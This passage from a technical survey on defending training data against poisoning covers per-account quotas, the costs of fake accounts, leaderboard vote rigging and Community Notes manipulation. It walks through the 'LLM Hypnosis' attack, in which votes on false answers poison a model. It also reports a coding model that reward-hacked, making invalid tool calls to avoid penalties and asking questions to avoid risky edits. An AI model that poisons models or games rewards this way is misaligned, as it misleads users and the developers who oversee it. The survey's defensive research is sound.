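One way to set a quota is to start with how much honest people contribute. In the worked example, 99 percent of honest users send 20 reports or fewer, so a quota of 20 restricts only 1 percent of them. *Differentially Private Stream Processing at Scale* (2023) recommends starting at the 99th percentile of use and running a few rounds of tests around it. In its own tests of limits from 1 to 50 on synthetic data, the best limit depended on the measure of success. It was about 5 for the number of categories kept in the results, 25 for the sum of the errors and 30 for a measure that gives large errors more weight.

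Most research on choosing a cap comes from differential privacy, where the developer adds enough noise to mask the most that any one user could contribute. A few very active users can therefore force the developer to add a lot of noise. A cap reduces the noise needed but discards data. Amin and colleagues analyse this trade-off between variance (the random error from the noise) and bias (the systematic error from the missing data).

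Their simplest case is a developer who wants to publish the total number of contributions. Let x_i be the number from user i, T the cap and ε the privacy parameter. The noise has an average size of T/ε, and the cap removes Σ max(0, x_i − T). The expected error is therefore at most

T/ε + Σ max(0, x_i − T).

Raising the cap T by one adds 1/ε to the noise and recovers one contribution from every user above the cap. This is worthwhile as long as more than 1/ε users are above it, so the best cap is roughly the (1/ε)-th largest contribution. With ε = 0.1, that is the tenth largest, regardless of how many users are in the dataset.

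Amin and colleagues tested this rule on MovieLens, a dataset of 20 million film ratings from 138,000 users. They compared it with caps at the median and at the 95th percentile. Each fixed percentile worked well for one value of ε but poorly for others.

For training a model, they bound the bias using r, the fraction of the data kept under the cap. If every user's data come from the same distribution, the cap causes no bias, however much data it discards. Otherwise the bound rises to 2√(1 − r). With r = 0.44, as in the worked example, this is about 1.5, which is too large to constrain a loss that lies between 0 and 1. In their simulations, the best cap affected only 2 to 8 users, whereas a quota of 20 in the worked example cuts back 10,000 honest users. They also suspect that when a few users supply a constant fraction of the data, no method can in general remove both kinds of error, even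 with unlimited data.

Later work mostly tries to choose the cap automatically. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (Liu, 2022) gives a method for counts over a known set of categories. Its error is at most about twice that of the best cap in hindsight. The analytics system in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) automatically sets any limits the analyst leaves out, because the analyst may not know how much people contribute. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) notes that keeping more than one example per user often helps even under strict privacy, since a larger dataset needs less noise and may be more varied.

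### Privacy caps and security caps

A developer can often use the same code to protect contributors' privacy and to defend against malicious contributors, since both involve limiting how much one contributor can change the result. The theory of the two problems also overlaps. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (Kamath, Majid and colleagues, 2026) builds its private algorithms from one designed to withstand malicious contributors, and the private versions still tolerate a small share of them.

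A privacy cap that is too loose makes everyone's results noisier, so a developer may accept substantial bias from a tighter cap to avoid the noise. If no noise is added, a loose cap does harm only to the extent that someone exploits it. Because one attacker may have hundreds of accounts, the total they can contribute, A × c, matters more for security than the cap per account, c.

Choosing a security cap from data that the attacker has already influenced is also dangerous. With ε = 0.01, the rule from Amin and colleagues would set the cap at the hundredth-largest contribution. In the worked example, the attacker's 200 accounts have the 200 largest contributions, so the cap would be 10,000 and would remove nothing. Even the 99th percentile rises from 20 to 500 when the developer includes the attacker's accounts. The increase is that large only because the example has three types of honest user,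 but a developer should still measure normal use on accounts it has reason to trust, or on data from before an attack.

*Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contains a rule for capping contributions. The developer assumes that at most a fraction α of its m contributors are malicious, and cuts the 2αm largest contributions to the size of the next largest. At least αm of those 2αm contributions come from honest contributors, so the attacker can't raise the cap above what each of these honest contributors supplied.

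If the developer in the worked example assumes α = 0.02 percent, the rule cuts the 400 largest contributions. The attacker made 200 of these, and the largest of the rest is 500, so the cap is 500 and no honest data are lost. With α = 1 percent, the rule cuts about 20,000 contributions and the cap falls to 20. The developer still has to guess how many contributors are malicious, but can see how much honest data each guess would remove.

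### Examples with several owners

Some examples involve several people. An email has a sender and recipients, and a shared document can have a dozen editors. If each example counts towards several people's quotas, choosing which examples to keep becomes much harder. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) shows that, even with a quota of one example per person, finding the largest permitted selection is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

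They propose a greedy method instead. It sorts the examples by number of owners, fewest first, then goes through the list once and keeps an example if none of its owners has reached the quota. Suppose Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave exchange five emails, and each person has a quota of 2:

- Alice to Bob: keep it. Alice and Bob each have one.
- Bob to Dave: keep it. Bob now has two and Dave has one.
- Carol to Bob: skip it, because Bob has reached his quota.
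- Dave to Carol: keep it. Dave has two and Carol has one.
- Alice to Bob and Carol: skip it, again because of Bob.

Three of the five emails remain, which is the best possible result here.

*Privacy Amplification for BandMF via $b$-Min-Sep Subsampling* (2026) reports a test of the greedy method on arXiv, a dataset of 1.9 million research papers in which each abstract belongs to all the paper's authors. With a quota of 2 per author, the greedy method kept 370,019 abstracts, while a slower exact method kept 374,663. With a quota of 3, they kept 475,831 and 482,128. The greedy method was within 1.3 percent of the largest possible selection at both quotas. The exact method did not finish for higher quotas. Even the largest selection at a quota of 2 used only about a fifth of the papers, although the median author has two papers.

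Sorting by number of owners biases the selection, because papers with more authors tended to make better training examples. A model trained on the greedy selection did noticeably worse than one trained on the same number of random papers. Ganesh and colleagues compare the difference to dividing ε by √2 or more. They also tried keeping more papers with many authors, but for arXiv the largest selection still gave the best results. Reducing the bias helped on an artificial dataset.

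More data is lost when users contribute uneven amounts. One comparison used artificial datasets of a million examples, with an average of eight examples per user and a quota of 1. The method kept about a third as many examples when a few users owned most of the data as when ownership was even.

Another variant went through the list repeatedly and used copies to fill the remaining quotas. This consistently helped on arXiv, because a larger dataset needs less noise. Copying looks like a bad idea against poisoning, since an attacker could submit a single example and the developer would make the copies.

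The greedy method processes one example at a time, which is slow for very large datasets. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that divides the work among many machines. In each round, the algorithm selects examples for every user with room left in their quota, and keeps an example only if it was selected for all of its owners. It normally uses the same random order for all users, generated by a hash function, so that it tends to select the same examples for different owners. Each user can have a different quota. The paper gives no experimental results.

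When the limit is meant to protect privacy, an example should count towards the quota of everyone it might reveal something about, including people who only received an email. When it is meant for security, the example should count towards the quota of anyone who could have written or altered it. If a message counted towards its recipient's quota, an attacker could use up that quota by sending 20 messages, which would keep the recipient's own data out of training. An example can count towards several people's quotas without weakening the limit on the attacker, as long as every poisoned example counts towards at least one of the attacker's accounts. The attacker can then still supply at most A × c poisoned examples.

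Ganesh and colleagues also tried a limit based on training time. Each user could appear at most once in any b consecutive batches, so with b = 50, a user could appear up to 20 times in 1,000 batches. This is meant to let some of the privacy noise cancel out between batches. The method did worse on arXiv than an ordinary cap, but better in some of the artificial tests. It may offer little extra protection against backdoors, since Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more poisoned examples when they were concentrated in a few batches.

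### Learning from untrusted batches

A quota improves security but excludes some honest data. A very low quota can also make attackers harder to detect, because several examples from one contributor can help to expose an attacker, and the quota discards that evidence.

Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, imagine a developer who wants to learn which words people mean when they mistype something. Millions of phones each supply a batch of k examples, and a share α of the phones is malicious. If the developer pools the examples without recording which phone sent each one, the error can be as large as α no matter how many phones take part. If the developer keeps the batches separate, the smallest error it can guarantee shrinks as the batches grow, roughly in proportion to α/√k.

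An attacker needs more accounts when each user contributes many reports, because each fake account must imitate a whole batch. Suppose the developer wants to know whether users label 50 or 51 percent of a certain kind of newsletter as spam. With one report per user, the two cases differ by one percentage point, so an attacker with about 1 percent of the accounts can make them look the same. With 100 reports per user, the developer can count how many of each user's reports are spam labels. That count averages 50 in one case and 51 in the other, with a typical spread of about 5 in both. The two patterns differ by about 8 percent, so the attacker needs roughly eight times as many accounts to hide the difference.

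More precisely, Qiao and Valiant prove that no method can guarantee an error below

2η + α/√(2k),

where η is how far honest contributors may differ from the overall distribution. Their measure of error adds up the differences between the true and estimated frequencies. They also give a method that comes within a constant factor of this limit if α is below 1/900. With identical honest users and α = 0.1 percent, the limit is 0.07 percent for one example per user and 0.007 percent for 100. *Tight and Robust Private Mean Estimation with Few Users* (2021) proves a lower bound with the same dependence on α and √k for averages.

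The original methods took exponential time in either the number of possible answers or the size of a batch. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) gave an alternative that can approach the limit, but its running time rises steeply as it does. Kamath and colleagues' algorithm runs in polynomial time and comes within a factor of about √log(1/α) of the limit. They also give evidence that a broad class of efficient methods can't do better.

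Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, extend the idea to classifiers. The limit that Kearns and Li proved applies when the developer cannot tell which examples came from the same source. If it can, and if fewer than half the sources are malicious, the error can approach the best possible as each source supplies more data. With G honest sources of k examples each, the extra error is at most about

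2s(Gk) + 6α · s(k),

where s(k) is the error that comes from learning with only k examples, typically around 1/√k. More sources shrink the first term but leave the second almost unchanged. If 10 percent of the sources are malicious and s(k) is exactly 1/√k, the second term is 0.42 for k = 2, 0.13 for k = 20 and 0.03 for k = 500. A quota of c fixes k at c, so the developer can't make up for a very low quota simply by recruiting more contributors.

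These results require the developer to use the grouping during training. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that merging the data and running a robust training method on the result does not work in general. One way to use the grouping is the scheme from the previous section, which trains classifiers on separate groups of accounts and lets them vote. To estimate averages, *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* calculates a plausible range from each contributor's data and keeps the largest set of contributors whose ranges all overlap.

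The advantage also depends on how many honest people have k examples to give. In the worked example, every user has at least two reports, and the attacker controls 0.02 percent of the accounts. But only 100,000 honest users have 20 or more reports. If the developer used only accounts with at least 20, the attacker's share would rise tenfold, to 0.2 percent, while √k would grow only about threefold. In *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination*, Ng, Berrett and Yu (2026) study unequal batches of normally distributed data, under privacy constraints and with the same malicious share at every batch size. They find that the best achievable error depends almost entirely on the most informative group of similar batches, which may be a small part of the data.

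Extreme values weaken the benefit of larger batches. When such values are so common that the variance is infinite, making batches a hundred times larger may reduce the error from malicious contributors by a factor of about five instead of ten.

The most doubtful assumption is that honest contributors are alike. Qiao and Valiant point out that people with wider fingers make different typing errors. In their formula, differences between honest users add 2η to the error, and larger batches don't reduce this term. If η is 5 percent and α is 0.1 percent, the gain from grouping is much smaller than the error from these differences. The theory also treats a user's examples as independent, but someone's 20 reports may all concern the same newsletter. In practice, grouping user feedback therefore probably helps less than √k suggests. The guarantees also concern overall error, so they don't rule out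 a backdoor that affects only a handful of inputs.

### Whose data a quota removes

All the honest data that a quota discards come from the most active contributors. In the worked example, the 10,000 most active users supply 58 percent of the honest reports without a quota but 5 percent with a quota of 20. These users may include employees who check mail for a whole company, or volunteers who know far more about spam than the average user.

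Suppose the heavy users mark 60 percent of newsletters as spam and everyone else marks 80 percent. The average over all honest reports is 68 percent. Without a quota, an attacker who marks everything "not spam" lowers it to 55 percent. A quota of 20 nearly eliminates the attacker's influence, but it also removes almost all of the heavy users' reports, so the average rises to 79 percent. That distorts the result nearly as much as the attack if the developer wants the average report, but improves it if the developer wants each person to count equally, since the average over people is 80 percent. A quota of 500 removes almost all of the attacker's influence and keeps the average at 68 percent.

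Small languages can lose more than this. If just 100 of the heavy users file all the reports on Icelandic mail, a quota of 20 cuts their 50,000 reports to 2,000. The quota also protects small languages poorly. An attacker who aims all 200 accounts at Icelandic mail supplies 4,000 of the 6,000 reports on it, or 67 percent, but only 0.1 percent of the whole dataset. Raising the quota to 500 restores the honest reports, but the attacker's share of the Icelandic reports stays at 67 percent because the attacker can also file 25 times as many.

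A developer can reduce the loss by giving higher quotas to contributors who have a good record or contribute in a scarce language. But each of those accounts can add more examples, which makes it more useful to an attacker who can steal it or build up a similar record.

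## Fake accounts and the price of getting round a limit

A quota limits each account, so an attacker who uses up one account's quota can continue from another. How well a quota works therefore depends on how hard it is for one party to get many accounts.

### Why one party can pose as many

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave this problem its name in the research literature. The paper is about peer-to-peer networks, where computers share work without a central server and can identify each other only through messages. A computer can check whether two identities belong to different parties by asking a trusted authority, testing the identities itself, or relying on other members to vouch for them.

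A test has to require a scarce resource. One of Douceur's examples is a puzzle that gives each identity a random number. The identity must quickly find an input that contains this number and whose hash ends in a given number of zeros. Each additional zero doubles the work, while checking an answer takes a single calculation. But the slowest honest computer must be able to solve the puzzle in time, so a machine 100 times as fast can pose as 100 members. Everyone must also take the test at the same time, or one machine can solve the puzzle for any number of identities, one after another.

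Vouching has similar weaknesses. If any 10 members can admit a newcomer, an attacker who controls 10 identities can admit as many more as they like. An attacker with a single ordinary computer can also gain extra identities if members run their tests at different times. In a network of 1,000 honest members, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of 10 and end up with 100 identities.

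Douceur concluded that large networks cannot meet the conditions for reliable tests and need some authority to vouch for identities. A company that runs a product could be that authority, but it has never met most of its users, so it usually relies on someone else's checks, such as a phone company's. Douceur calls this implicit certification and warns that changes elsewhere can undermine it. For instance, one storage network identified computers partly by their network addresses, and a proposed privacy extension to internet addressing would have removed much of the central control over who gets an address.

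Phone checks at sign-up have the same flaw as puzzles that members solve at different times. A user only needs to control a number long enough to receive one text message, so an attacker can then give the number up. For tests of storage space, Douceur suggested repeating the test later and expelling any identity that fails. A service could similarly ask for a new phone code from time to time, so that an attacker has to keep paying for every number.

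A quota thus sets a price for poisoned examples and leaves the total open to anyone willing to pay.

### What an attack costs

Suppose an attacker wants to place N examples under a quota of c per account. Each account costs a to obtain and u per month to maintain for t months, each example costs v to submit, and F covers any preparation. The total is

cost = F + ⌈N/c⌉ × (a + ut) + Nv,

where ⌈N/c⌉ is N divided by c, rounded up to a whole number of accounts. The formula combines two published cost models, one by Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, and one by Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*.

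In the earlier spam-filter example with a quota of 20, the attacker needed 13 accounts to place 250 examples and about 44,200 to regain a share of 18.9 percent. If the product grows to ten times its size, the attacker needs about 442,000 accounts for the same share, but still needs only 13 to place 250 examples.

Many platforms text a code to each new user's phone, and vendors with large banks of SIM cards sell access to these codes, so fake accounts have a market price. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, describes a University of Cambridge index of the codes' daily prices in 197 countries. The university's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) puts the average price over the year to July 2025 at $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buying one requires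 photo ID. For accounts that need a working number for longer, Selvam and colleagues use the price of a cheap US prepaid plan, $3 a month.

The table applies these prices to the spam filter. It leaves out preparation and the work of filing reports.

| What each account needs | Price per account | 13 accounts (250 examples) | 44,200 accounts (18.9% of the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code, US number | $0.26 | $3.38 | $11,492 |
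| One code, Japanese number | $4.93 | $64 | $217,906 |
| A phone plan for one month | $3 | $39 | $132,600 |
| A phone plan for six months | $18 | $234 | $795,600 |

The quota makes it expensive for an attacker to regain a large share of the data, but the 13 accounts needed to supply 250 examples cost less than a cup of coffee at the US price. Raising their total cost to $10,000 would require a price of about $770 per account, and few honest people would pay that to report spam.

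A developer can make a small attack more expensive by lowering the quota or by making accounts harder to get. Cutting the quota from 20 to 1 raises the number of accounts needed for 250 examples from 13 to 250, and the cost from $3.38 to $65. Keeping the quota at 20 but accepting only phone numbers as expensive as Japanese ones raises the cost by almost exactly the same amount. The lower quota, however, discards nearly three quarters of the honest reports kept under the quota of 20, while the stricter phone check excludes only people who can't or won't pass it.

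These prices are rough averages over many platforms. Worldwide, a code cost an average of $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.08 for Meta. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes worked 21 percent of the time and another's over 90 percent. If buyers had to pay for failures, a success rate of 21 percent would raise the effective US price to about $1.24. Much of the difference between the vendors came from the type of SIM, since platforms can recognise many virtual numbers but find it much harder to tell a vendor's physical SIM from an ordinary customer's.

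Large orders might also push prices up. In the month before national elections, the average price rose by 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp, probably because of extra demand. But vendors hold millions of codes for US and UK numbers, so 44,200 accounts may not strain the supply much. If a developer accepts numbers from every country, an attacker can also buy the cheapest ones, and Russian numbers averaged $0.08.

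Labour can cost more than the accounts. Selvam and colleagues estimate that submitting one rating by hand takes ten seconds, which costs $0.05 at California's minimum wage. Using up a quota of 20 then costs $1, about four times the price of a US code. Software can bring the labour cost close to zero, so developers try to block automated reports.

### Votes on a model leaderboard

The two cost models come from voting systems, which are only an analogy for training data. A vote changes a published score directly, while a training example has an effect only if it changes what a model learns. But voting systems and training data collection both accept contributions from strangers and limit how much each account can contribute.

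Huang and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The researchers showed that an attacker could usually tell which model had written an answer and could then vote for a favourite. They simulated the attack offline using 1.7 million past votes. Moving a model from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes. The attacker could not choose which models appeared, so casting those votes took about 206,000 prompts. The site's developers, who worked with the researchers, knew of no real attempt.

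The cost of an attack therefore depends on which action the site limits. With a limit of 20 votes per account, the attacker would need 157 accounts, or about $41 worth of US phone codes. A limit of 20 prompts would raise this to 10,300 accounts and about $2,700. A developer who collects feedback on randomly chosen outputs could likewise limit how many outputs an account can request, as well as how many it can rate.

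Huang and colleagues suggest setting the limit at a quantile of honest use, such as the median, measured after excluding known attackers. For the spam filter, the median is 2 reports, and a limit that low would discard 77 percent of the honest data. A voting site with enough voters can more easily do without its heaviest users' votes above the limit.

The site could also raise the cost of each action by requiring a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle meant to stop software, though attackers can pay services to solve these. It could also ignore or give less weight to votes on prompts that someone has used before. The simplest way to recognise a model is to study its answers to one prompt in advance, which costs about $2.20 per prompt. If all 206,000 prompts had to be new, this preparation would cost about $450,000, far more than the accounts. Discounting repeated prompts would do little against a model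 that an attacker can recognise from any answer, for instance by a hidden watermark.

Another defence looks for unusual voters. From past votes, the site estimates how likely an honest user is to make each choice, P(x_i), and calculates

T = −2 Σ ln P(x_i)

over a user's votes. T is large when someone often makes choices that honest users rarely make. The site then simulates many honest users and flags anyone whose T is among the highest 1 percent.

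Suppose honest users side with the majority 70 percent of the time and each vote is independent. Out of 20 votes, an honest user casts 6 against the majority on average, and the test flags anyone who casts 12 or more. An attacker who knows this can cast 11 hostile votes and side with the majority on the other 9. To cast 250 hostile votes, the attacker needs 23 accounts instead of 13. At $0.26 per account, that raises the cost from $3.38 to $5.98. The test would also flag about 0.5 percent of honest users, or 5,000 people in a million.

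The test showed a similar weakness in the experiments. It caught attackers who voted at random whenever their favourite wasn't involved, but attackers who followed the public ranking in those votes easily avoided it. The researchers then tried publishing a slightly altered ranking, so that anyone who copied it would vote differently from real voters. Larger alterations exposed more attackers but also made the published ranking less accurate. A spam filter has no public ranking to copy, so fake accounts may be harder to disguise, though a spammer can guess how most people would label an obvious scam.

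Cost estimates can also become outdated when someone finds a better attack. Chatbot Arena calculates all its scores together, so a vote between two other models can also help the one an attacker is promoting. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, used this to improve a model's rank with hundreds of votes, where the earlier method could take more than 10,000 prompts to gain a single place. At a limit of 20 per account, an attacker would need a few dozen accounts instead of 500. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, later found a simple voting rule that avoids recalculating the scores before each vote. On a dataset of about 100,000 votes, gaining two or three places took fewer than 2,000 added votes.

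### Ratings of fact-checks

Selvam and colleagues examined Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which users write short corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. Several of the researchers work on the system at xAI. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other support it, which makes the system harder to manipulate than a simple majority vote.

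The algorithm predicts user u's rating of note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n,

where μ is the average rating and i_u describes how generous the user is. The numbers f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale that mostly corresponds to political orientation. Their product accounts for support from one side, so i_n reflects the support that remains. X shows the note if i_n is above a threshold, typically 0.40.

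A user's place on the scale depends only on past ratings, which an attacker can invent. In a simulation on real data, 100 fake accounts each rated 100 existing notes and ended up spread over most of the scale. These accounts can then give a chosen note the same rating and look like people from opposite sides who agree. Among notes that scored below the median, up to 10.7 percent could pass the threshold with fewer than 10 added ratings.

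Selvam and colleagues estimate that 10 ratings from 10 accounts would cost $30.50 per note, with $30 going to one month of phone service and $0.50 to the work. They conclude that most of the cost is keeping up the accounts. However, the estimate leaves out the ratings that give each account its history. At $0.05 each, 100 ratings on each of 10 accounts would cost $50, more than the phone plans. Accounts must also be six months old before they can rate notes, and keeping the numbers for that long would raise the phone bill to $180. A first note may therefore cost a few hundred dollars if people do the work by hand. Later notes cost less if the attacker can reuse the accounts.

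The estimate leaves out several of X's safeguards. X looks for groups of accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes, and it recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 percent of raters. Both make it riskier to reuse accounts. X also requires at least four positive ratings from each side of the scale, but this hardly affects attackers whose accounts already cover both sides.

The study's most promising defence is to ask a random sample of users for ratings. If only 1 percent of users can rate a given note, an attacker needs about 100 times as many accounts to have the same number in the sample. This raises the estimated cost to about $3,000 per note. X uses a milder version. Everyone can still rate any note, but X calculates a second score from only the ratings it requested, and doesn't show the note if the two scores differ too much.

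Random requests work because they stop the attacker from choosing a target. Ten accounts are a tiny fraction of all raters, but they can be a large part of the few dozen people who rate one note. Similarly, the attacker with 200 accounts supplied 67 percent of the Icelandic spam reports under a quota of 20. Suppose 50,000 honest people receive Icelandic mail, as do all 200 of the attacker's accounts. If the developer asks a random sample of recipients to label messages, the attacker's accounts make up about 0.4 percent of those it might ask. The developer could train on everyone's reports and use the requested labels to check the result. This check should reveal a general shift in how the filter treats Icelandic mail, but probably not a backdoor with a trigger that none of the sampled messages contain.

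### What barriers cost honest users

Anything that makes accounts more expensive for attackers also affects honest users, though often not equally. Most people already have a phone number, so verifying it takes them a minute, while an attacker has to pay for every extra number. But phone verification shuts out people without a suitable number and discourages those who don't want to give theirs. Huang and colleagues add that people may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous, which could change the data even if everyone stays. On Community Notes, anonymity also protects raters from retaliation.

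Requiring payment works similarly. If a developer trained the filter only on data from accounts with a $10 monthly subscription, 13 accounts would cost an attacker $130. The subscription price would seem low to honest users who already subscribe, but the filter would learn nothing from people who use the free version.

Requiring accounts to reach a certain age before their reports count doesn't affect established users. New users have to wait, and so does an attacker who needs to replace accounts that the developer has closed. But an attacker can open accounts well in advance, and some vendors sell existing ones. The Cambridge prices cover only the phone codes, so they are little help in estimating what an account with six months of history costs.

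A reputation system gives more weight to accounts whose past reports proved correct. An attacker can build a good record by reporting obvious spam, just as the fake accounts on Community Notes built up their histories. At $0.05 a report, 100 correct reports cost $5 per account, and they slightly improve the filter before the attack begins. A reputation system can also penalise honest people with unusual views or mail, especially if the developer judges reports by whether most other users agree.

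With random requests, honest users have to do little more than answer an occasional question. But the developer has to wait for answers, which slows data collection, and needs a large pool of people willing to respond.

None of these barriers stops an attacker who recruits real people. Huang and colleagues consider it almost impossible to keep out a well-funded attacker who hires many users to submit votes that look legitimate. Such an attack involves no fake accounts to detect, and its price depends on what those users charge.

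### Quotas without names

To enforce a quota, a developer normally has to record who sent each report, which users may dislike if the reports concern their private mail. Anonymous credentials let the developer enforce the quota without this record. The best-known example is Privacy Pass, a protocol that lets someone pass a check once and prove it later without revealing their identity.

For a weekly quota of 20 reports, it could work as follows:

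1. The user logs in, and a server called the issuer confirms that the account has some of its quota left.
2. The user's device creates a random token. It disguises the token by combining it with a second random number, and sends only the disguised version.
3. The issuer signs the disguised token and deducts one from the account's quota.
4. The device removes the disguise. It now has a valid signature on a token that the issuer has never seen.
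5. Later, the device sends a report with the token and signature but no account name. The server checks the signature, rejects the token if someone has already used it, and otherwise accepts the report.

One version of the protocol uses RSA, a common type of digital signature. This example of how the disguise works uses small numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the 7th power and keeps the 7 secret. Anyone can check a signature by raising it to the 3rd power.

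Suppose the device's token corresponds to the number 5, and the device picks 2 as its random number. It calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33, and sends 7 to the issuer. The issuer calculates 7⁷, which leaves a remainder of 28, and returns 28. The device divides this by 2 and gets 14. Since 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5, the number 14 is a valid signature on 5, although the issuer saw only 7 and 28. A different random number could have turned another token into the same 7, so the issuer can't tell which token it signed. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, which makes it impractical to work out the secret.

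Users could save up tokens and spend them all at once, so the issuer must change its signing key regularly and let old tokens expire. The device also has to fetch a separate token for every report. Later designs, such as Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials, avoid this by issuing one credential that works a fixed number of times. The device holds a secret that the issuer has certified. For each report, it combines the secret with the current week and a number from 1 to 20 to produce a tag, and attaches a mathematical proof that it followed these rules. The proof doesn't reveal the secret. A 21st report would have to reuse a number, which would produce a tag the server has already received. The next week, the same numbers produce new tags, which nobody can link to the old ones.

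These protocols enforce the quota but don't make accounts more expensive. An attacker with 13 accounts can get 13 sets of tokens and place 250 examples as before. Users can also give away or sell unused tokens. The protocols hide only the account name, so a network address or the content of a report may still identify the sender.

The developer can also no longer group reports by sender, so it can't look for unusual voters, assign all of one account's reports to the same classifier in a vote, or use one bad report to find and delete everything else the attacker sent. One compromise is to leave the report number out of the tag, so that all of a user's reports in one week carry the same pseudonym. The server can then count and examine them together, but it can't connect them to a named account or to the same user's reports from another week.

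## Training on user feedback and product telemetry

A spam report is already a training example because it pairs a message with a label, but most user actions have to be turned into examples. When a programmer keeps a suggested line of code, for instance, the model's developer has to decide how highly to rate the suggestion and how strongly the model should learn from it. The developer can use both decisions to limit what an attacker can do.

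### From click to weights

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor trains Composer, a model that edits code on request. Their post dates from March 2026. The method is reinforcement learning, in which the developer assigns each of the model's actions a number called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded actions more likely. One cycle takes about five hours:

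1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version of the model.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. A training step adjusts the model's weights, which are its parameters.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites.
5. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases the new version, and users' responses to it feed the next cycle.

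Cursor hasn't published Composer's reward formula, but Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified one for Tab, the company's suggestion model. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model learns to show suggestions that users accept more than 25 percent of the time. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's size, among other things.

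Suppose an attacker supplies a share s of the responses to one kind of suggestion and always accepts. The observed acceptance rate becomes s + (1 − s)p. To push the rate past the threshold, the attacker needs 6.25 percent of the responses if honest users accept 20 percent of these suggestions, and 16.7 percent if they accept 10 percent. Ten thousand malicious clicks a day would be a negligible part of Tab's 400 million daily requests, but they could easily exceed 6.25 percent of the responses to suggestions about an obscure software library. However, the attacker can only reward suggestions that the model already makes.

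Cursor measured the effect on Composer with an A/B test, which assigns users at random to the old or the new model. The new model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Cursor reported these figures itself and gave no error margins.

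### Gaming by the model and poisoning by users

A model can also learn bad behaviour from honest users when the reward has a loophole, which is known as reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases. Composer often has to call tools, for instance to read a file. Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

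The first case shows that if a rule discards training examples based on the model's behavior, the model can learn to trigger the rule. A quota avoids this problem because it depends only on who contributed the example.

Users did not lie in either case, so limits on contributors would not have helped. The loopholes were in the reward and would have shown up in every account's data. In a poisoning attack, the reward formula may be fine while the users' responses are false. A developer who notices a strange new behaviour can therefore check which accounts' feedback rewarded it. A loophole should appear across the whole user base, while an attack by one party should be concentrated in fewer accounts, unless that party has very many.

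Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch than simulated tasks do, because people with work to finish won't put up with it. Their argument assumes that users want good code. An attacker who keeps accepting insecure code makes a bad model look like an improvement. Simulated tasks avoid that risk but have loopholes of their own. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Cursor warned that training on more synthetic tasks had made a later version of Composer more prone to reward hacking.

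Cursor states in its *Data Use & Privacy Overview* that it does not train on data from users who switch on Privacy Mode. When Privacy Mode is off, Cursor may store and train on users' prompts, code and editor actions. Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026. Cursor has said that Privacy Mode still keeps users' code out of training with SpaceX's Grok 4.5 model.

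The two technical posts and the data policy don't mention a cap per account, a minimum account age or lower weights for heavy users. Cursor may well have such limits and keep them secret, since publishing them would help attackers. But without knowing the limits, outsiders can't estimate how many accounts an attack would take. Privacy Mode also raises the poisoned share, because it removes honest users' data while an attacker will leave it off. If half of the honest data is excluded, an attacker's 1 percent becomes about 2 percent.

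### What one user's votes can do

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one ordinary user could change a language model for everyone through prompts and votes alone. The attacker cannot write the model's answers, so the prompt asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one. The attacker then votes for the false statement. Later training makes the model more likely to repeat it, even to people who never use the attacker's prompt.

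The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The team trained it on 2,000 examples of feedback, 200 of which were poisoned to make it treat an invented animal as real. In a multiple-choice test, the model chose the false statement 5 percent of the time before training and 51 percent afterwards. When the attacker's prompts also contained the question other users would ask, the figure rose to 65 percent.

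In a test with fake financial news, the model picked the false headline 34 percent of the time without poisoned votes and 73 percent of the time with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. As in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The proposed explanation is that ordinary feedback on unrelated topics doesn't counteract the attacker's votes.

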